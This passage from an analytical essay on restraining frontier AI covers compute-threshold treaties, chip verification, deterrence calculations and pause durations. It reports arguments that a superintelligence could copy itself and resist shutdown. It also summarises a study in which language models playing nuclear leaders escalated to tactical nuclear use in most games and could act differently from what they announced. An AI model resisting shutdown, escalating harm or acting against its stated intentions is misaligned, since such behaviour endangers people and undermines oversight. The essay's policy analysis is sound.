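Disasters have not always led to restraint, and restraint has sometimes come before any disaster. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings in 1945, and the taboo grew out of later protest and diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe, cited by Hatz, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed giving nuclear technology to an international body. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By contrast, the delegates at The Hague banned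 gas shells in 1899 before anyone had developed one, and in 1974 biologists stopped experiments whose hazards were only potential. Both groups gave up little, however. It is harder to find states that agreed to give up a lot before anything had gone wrong.

AI also lacks a line as simple as "no nuclear weapons". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that campaigners base their red lines for AI on weapons bans, but that the thresholds are mostly qualitative or refer to a model's abilities. Developers often don't know what those abilities are until they have trained the model.

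One reply is to limit the computing that goes into training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

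Any such number is arbitrary, but so was Japan's 1 per cent ceiling on defence spending, which worked because everyone could see when the government exceeded it. The greater problem is that the number would have to keep falling, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. Each time negotiators lowered the limit, they would reopen the argument about where it belonged, and people would find it much harder to treat the limit as natural if it kept changing.

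### Usefulness

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows or bans a chemical according to its purpose. Such a rule is harder to apply to AI, because one model can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful both to engineers who want to fix them and to attackers who want to exploit them.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replies that a ban could be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and governments could make exceptions for supervised medical AI. The public would lose only the next generation of models, which it isn't demanding. This is a good answer for most users but a poor one for the companies and their investors, who have paid for data centres expecting future models to be worth far more than present ones.

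### Whether AI could become shameful

AI researchers are well paid and widely admired, and governments treat leadership in AI as a source of national pride. But that prestige may not last. Nuclear weapons were prestigious too, and the campaign that Tannenwald describes still stigmatized their use.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than regulation could. Decades of films and novels have prepared people to fear intelligent machines, and Miller expected real grievances to turn that fear into outrage. Professionals who lost their jobs to AI would have the skills and time to organize. Sexual uses, such as fake pornography of real people, would cause disgust, and criminals or terrorists would use AI to kill. The industry would then lose talented people to work that their families respected, and investors and suppliers would avoid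 companies they saw as tainted. Laws would be easier to pass, and easier to enforce because ordinary people would report violations. In the inequality pS + C ≥ G, stigma would raise both the penalty S and the internal cost C.

Critics of the argument objected that people have long been outraged by sex and violence on the internet and in video games, yet both industries flourished. AI is also potentially much more profitable than most stigmatized activities, and at least one government is likely to consider it essential to national security. Miller answered that other fields, such as behaviour genetics, had also promised great benefits before stigma held them back, and that a public that despised AI would stop believing in its benefits.

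A more damaging objection is that outrage about fake pornography or lost jobs may not extend to the research most likely to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, public opposition to nuclear technology helped make power stations expensive and rare while the superpowers went on building warheads. Miller also exaggerates how quickly stigma produced a ban on chemical weapons, since states remained free to make and store them until the 1990s. Stigma could still help, particularly by making a treaty popular, but campaigners would have to direct it at a specific act, such as training a model beyond an agreed limit.

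### Few builders, many possible copies

A norm is easier to maintain among a few actors, and for now only a few can build frontier AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips. Running the trained model takes only a few, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy. Barnett concludes that governments should stop such models from being trained, since controlling them afterwards would mean monitoring far more computers.

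Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that dangerous technologies do not always spread. Nuclear proliferation fizzled out even though the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. But making a bomb still requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which can't be downloaded the way an AI model can.

### Checking the chips

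Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement and divides verification into three tasks: monitoring chips in known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

They think inspectors could do the first two. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use to see what a data centre was doing, and shut it down if doubts remained. New chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced chips, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

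Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 such chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has linked only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better.

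Scher and colleagues would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers because, they argue, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. That might work well in open societies, but the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, for about 16 years.

Verification would be imperfect, as it is for chemical weapons, but probably good enough at first to expose a very large secret project. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, violators would face sanctions and, if these failed, other action to disrupt their AI development. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the signatories could not switch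 off one another's chips, in which case a great power would keep to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation.

### Protection for those who abstain

Japan and West Germany could go without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own. A country that went without advanced AI would want a similar assurance against any country that developed it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them, so that they would not attack first out of fear. "Restraint" here means restraint in using AI, not in building it. One method is a costly signal, such as a public pledge that would damage the country's reputation if broken. Another is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a measure that makes the feared attack very difficult or impossible.

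Costly signals have two weaknesses. First, if AI made the United States overwhelmingly powerful, the gain from breaking its pledge could be far larger than the damage to its reputation, so an aggressive government would make the same pledge as a peaceful one and break it once it had the power. Second, a sincere government may lose an election, or change its mind once it has the power. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be difficult if everyone were certain the United States would gain such an advantage, but more feasible if rivals were unsure, because it would then take less to keep them from attacking.

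The risk of losing control of AI gives states a different reason to abstain, which doesn't depend on trusting a rival's intentions. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligence could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. No state has an interest in anyone building such a system. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise regard loss of control as the new danger of an AI race, alongside the familiar dangers of being overtaken and starting a war.

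The argument concerns G, the gain from breaking the rule. Let V be the value to a government of a superintelligence it controls, L its loss if control fails, and q the probability of failure. Then

G = (1 − q)V − qL.

If V is 10, L is 100 and q is 5 per cent, G is 4.5 and the government is tempted to build. Once q is above about 9 per cent, G is negative and the government would abstain even without enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says that people who expect defection are imagining leaders who put the risk at about 5 per cent, and that leaders who understood the evidence would see building superintelligence as suicide. Most experts are less certain. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same research institute as Barnett and favour a long halt, report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent.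 Because that is so close to the 9 per cent threshold, reasonable governments could decide either to build or to abstain.

The calculation also assumes that a state avoids the danger by abstaining. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, the abstaining state still faces most of the risk and has given up its chance of the benefits. Fear of losing control is therefore a strong reason to join an agreement and keep it, but a weak reason to stop alone. Even the website calls for monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

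### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

A race could also affect the older norm against using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race might encourage states to let AI make nuclear decisions. Several governments have given assurances against this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launches, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to follow it.

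In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then picked an action without seeing the other's choice. The available actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the one a model picked did not have to match its announcement.

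Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war happened only three times, two of them due to a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in only 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one.

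The models did treat all-out nuclear war as a special threshold, but human leaders since 1945 have placed that threshold much lower, at any nuclear use. Payne suggests that the models may lack the horror that restrains people, or that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we know only about crises that ended without nuclear use. The surveys in which about half of Americans approved of a nuclear strike give the second explanation some support.

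The 95 per cent figure should not be read as a forecast. The crises were fictional, with winners and losers, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might never return. Only models played, so the study does not show how people would have acted in the same games. However, Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

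These results suggest that a norm officials have internalized doesn't automatically carry over to the systems that advise or replace them. A model learns from the literature on the taboo, but also from decades of Cold War writing in which strategists treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If a government delegated the decision to a model, the internal cost C would be whatever the developers had managed to train into it. GPT-5.2 became less restrained under time pressure, although it still tried to confine its strikes to military targets and never chose full nuclear war. Requiring a human to approve any launch would be safer than assuming that the model will follow the norm.

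### Whether enforcement could last long enough

The state rules that took hold needed roughly 15 to 37 years. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, which would leave enough time for a norm to form. But forecasts have shortened quickly since, and many people now expect this within a decade. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts of between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research. If a norm against building uncontrollable AI began to form in 2023 and developed as fast as Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons, it would take hold in 2038.

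Enforcement would have to cover the gap. Governments can sustain it for that long when they want to, as the Soviet Union did with Finland's arms limits for 43 years. But Finnish aircraft were no harder to count in 1989 than in 1947, whereas AI limits become harder to check every year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100 chips today and that number falls by a factor of three each year, about 15 chips would be enough after eight years, fewer than the draft treaty would monitor. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year, and at that rate the same fall would take just over two years. Even at the threefold rate, controls on chips alone would fail in about half the time that the quickest state norm needed.

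Growing computing power also limits how long a pause can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly continued while the leader stopped. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years it would need less than six. The leader then has less time to react and must pay for closer monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research extends the period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The numbers are illustrative, but all three fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test. Some of the treaty proposals include a cap on chip production, which would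 slow the decline in the leader's time to react.

The unused chips could also make the end of a pause dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's warning that progress might then be extremely fast.

Limits on research would give enforcement more time by slowing progress on the algorithms that make small clusters dangerous. They also depend on a small profession, and professional norms can form faster than national ones, as the biologists' pause of 1974 did. But within two years that agreement needed the threat of lost research grants to back it, and no public agency has that leverage over private AI companies. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less once AI can do the research, as it is already beginning to do. A norm among researchers would therefore have to form within a few years and have legal backing almost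 from the start.

If it did, AI restraint might not need as long as the nuclear taboo, because it need not be permanent. Most proposals would lift the limits once developers could show that more powerful systems were safe. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing them. Companies might, however, spend that period preparing to race when it ends. To prevent that, they would have to accept a duty not to build what they cannot control, and that duty would have to outlast the limits, much as the biologists' sense of duty outlasted most of their specific restrictions.
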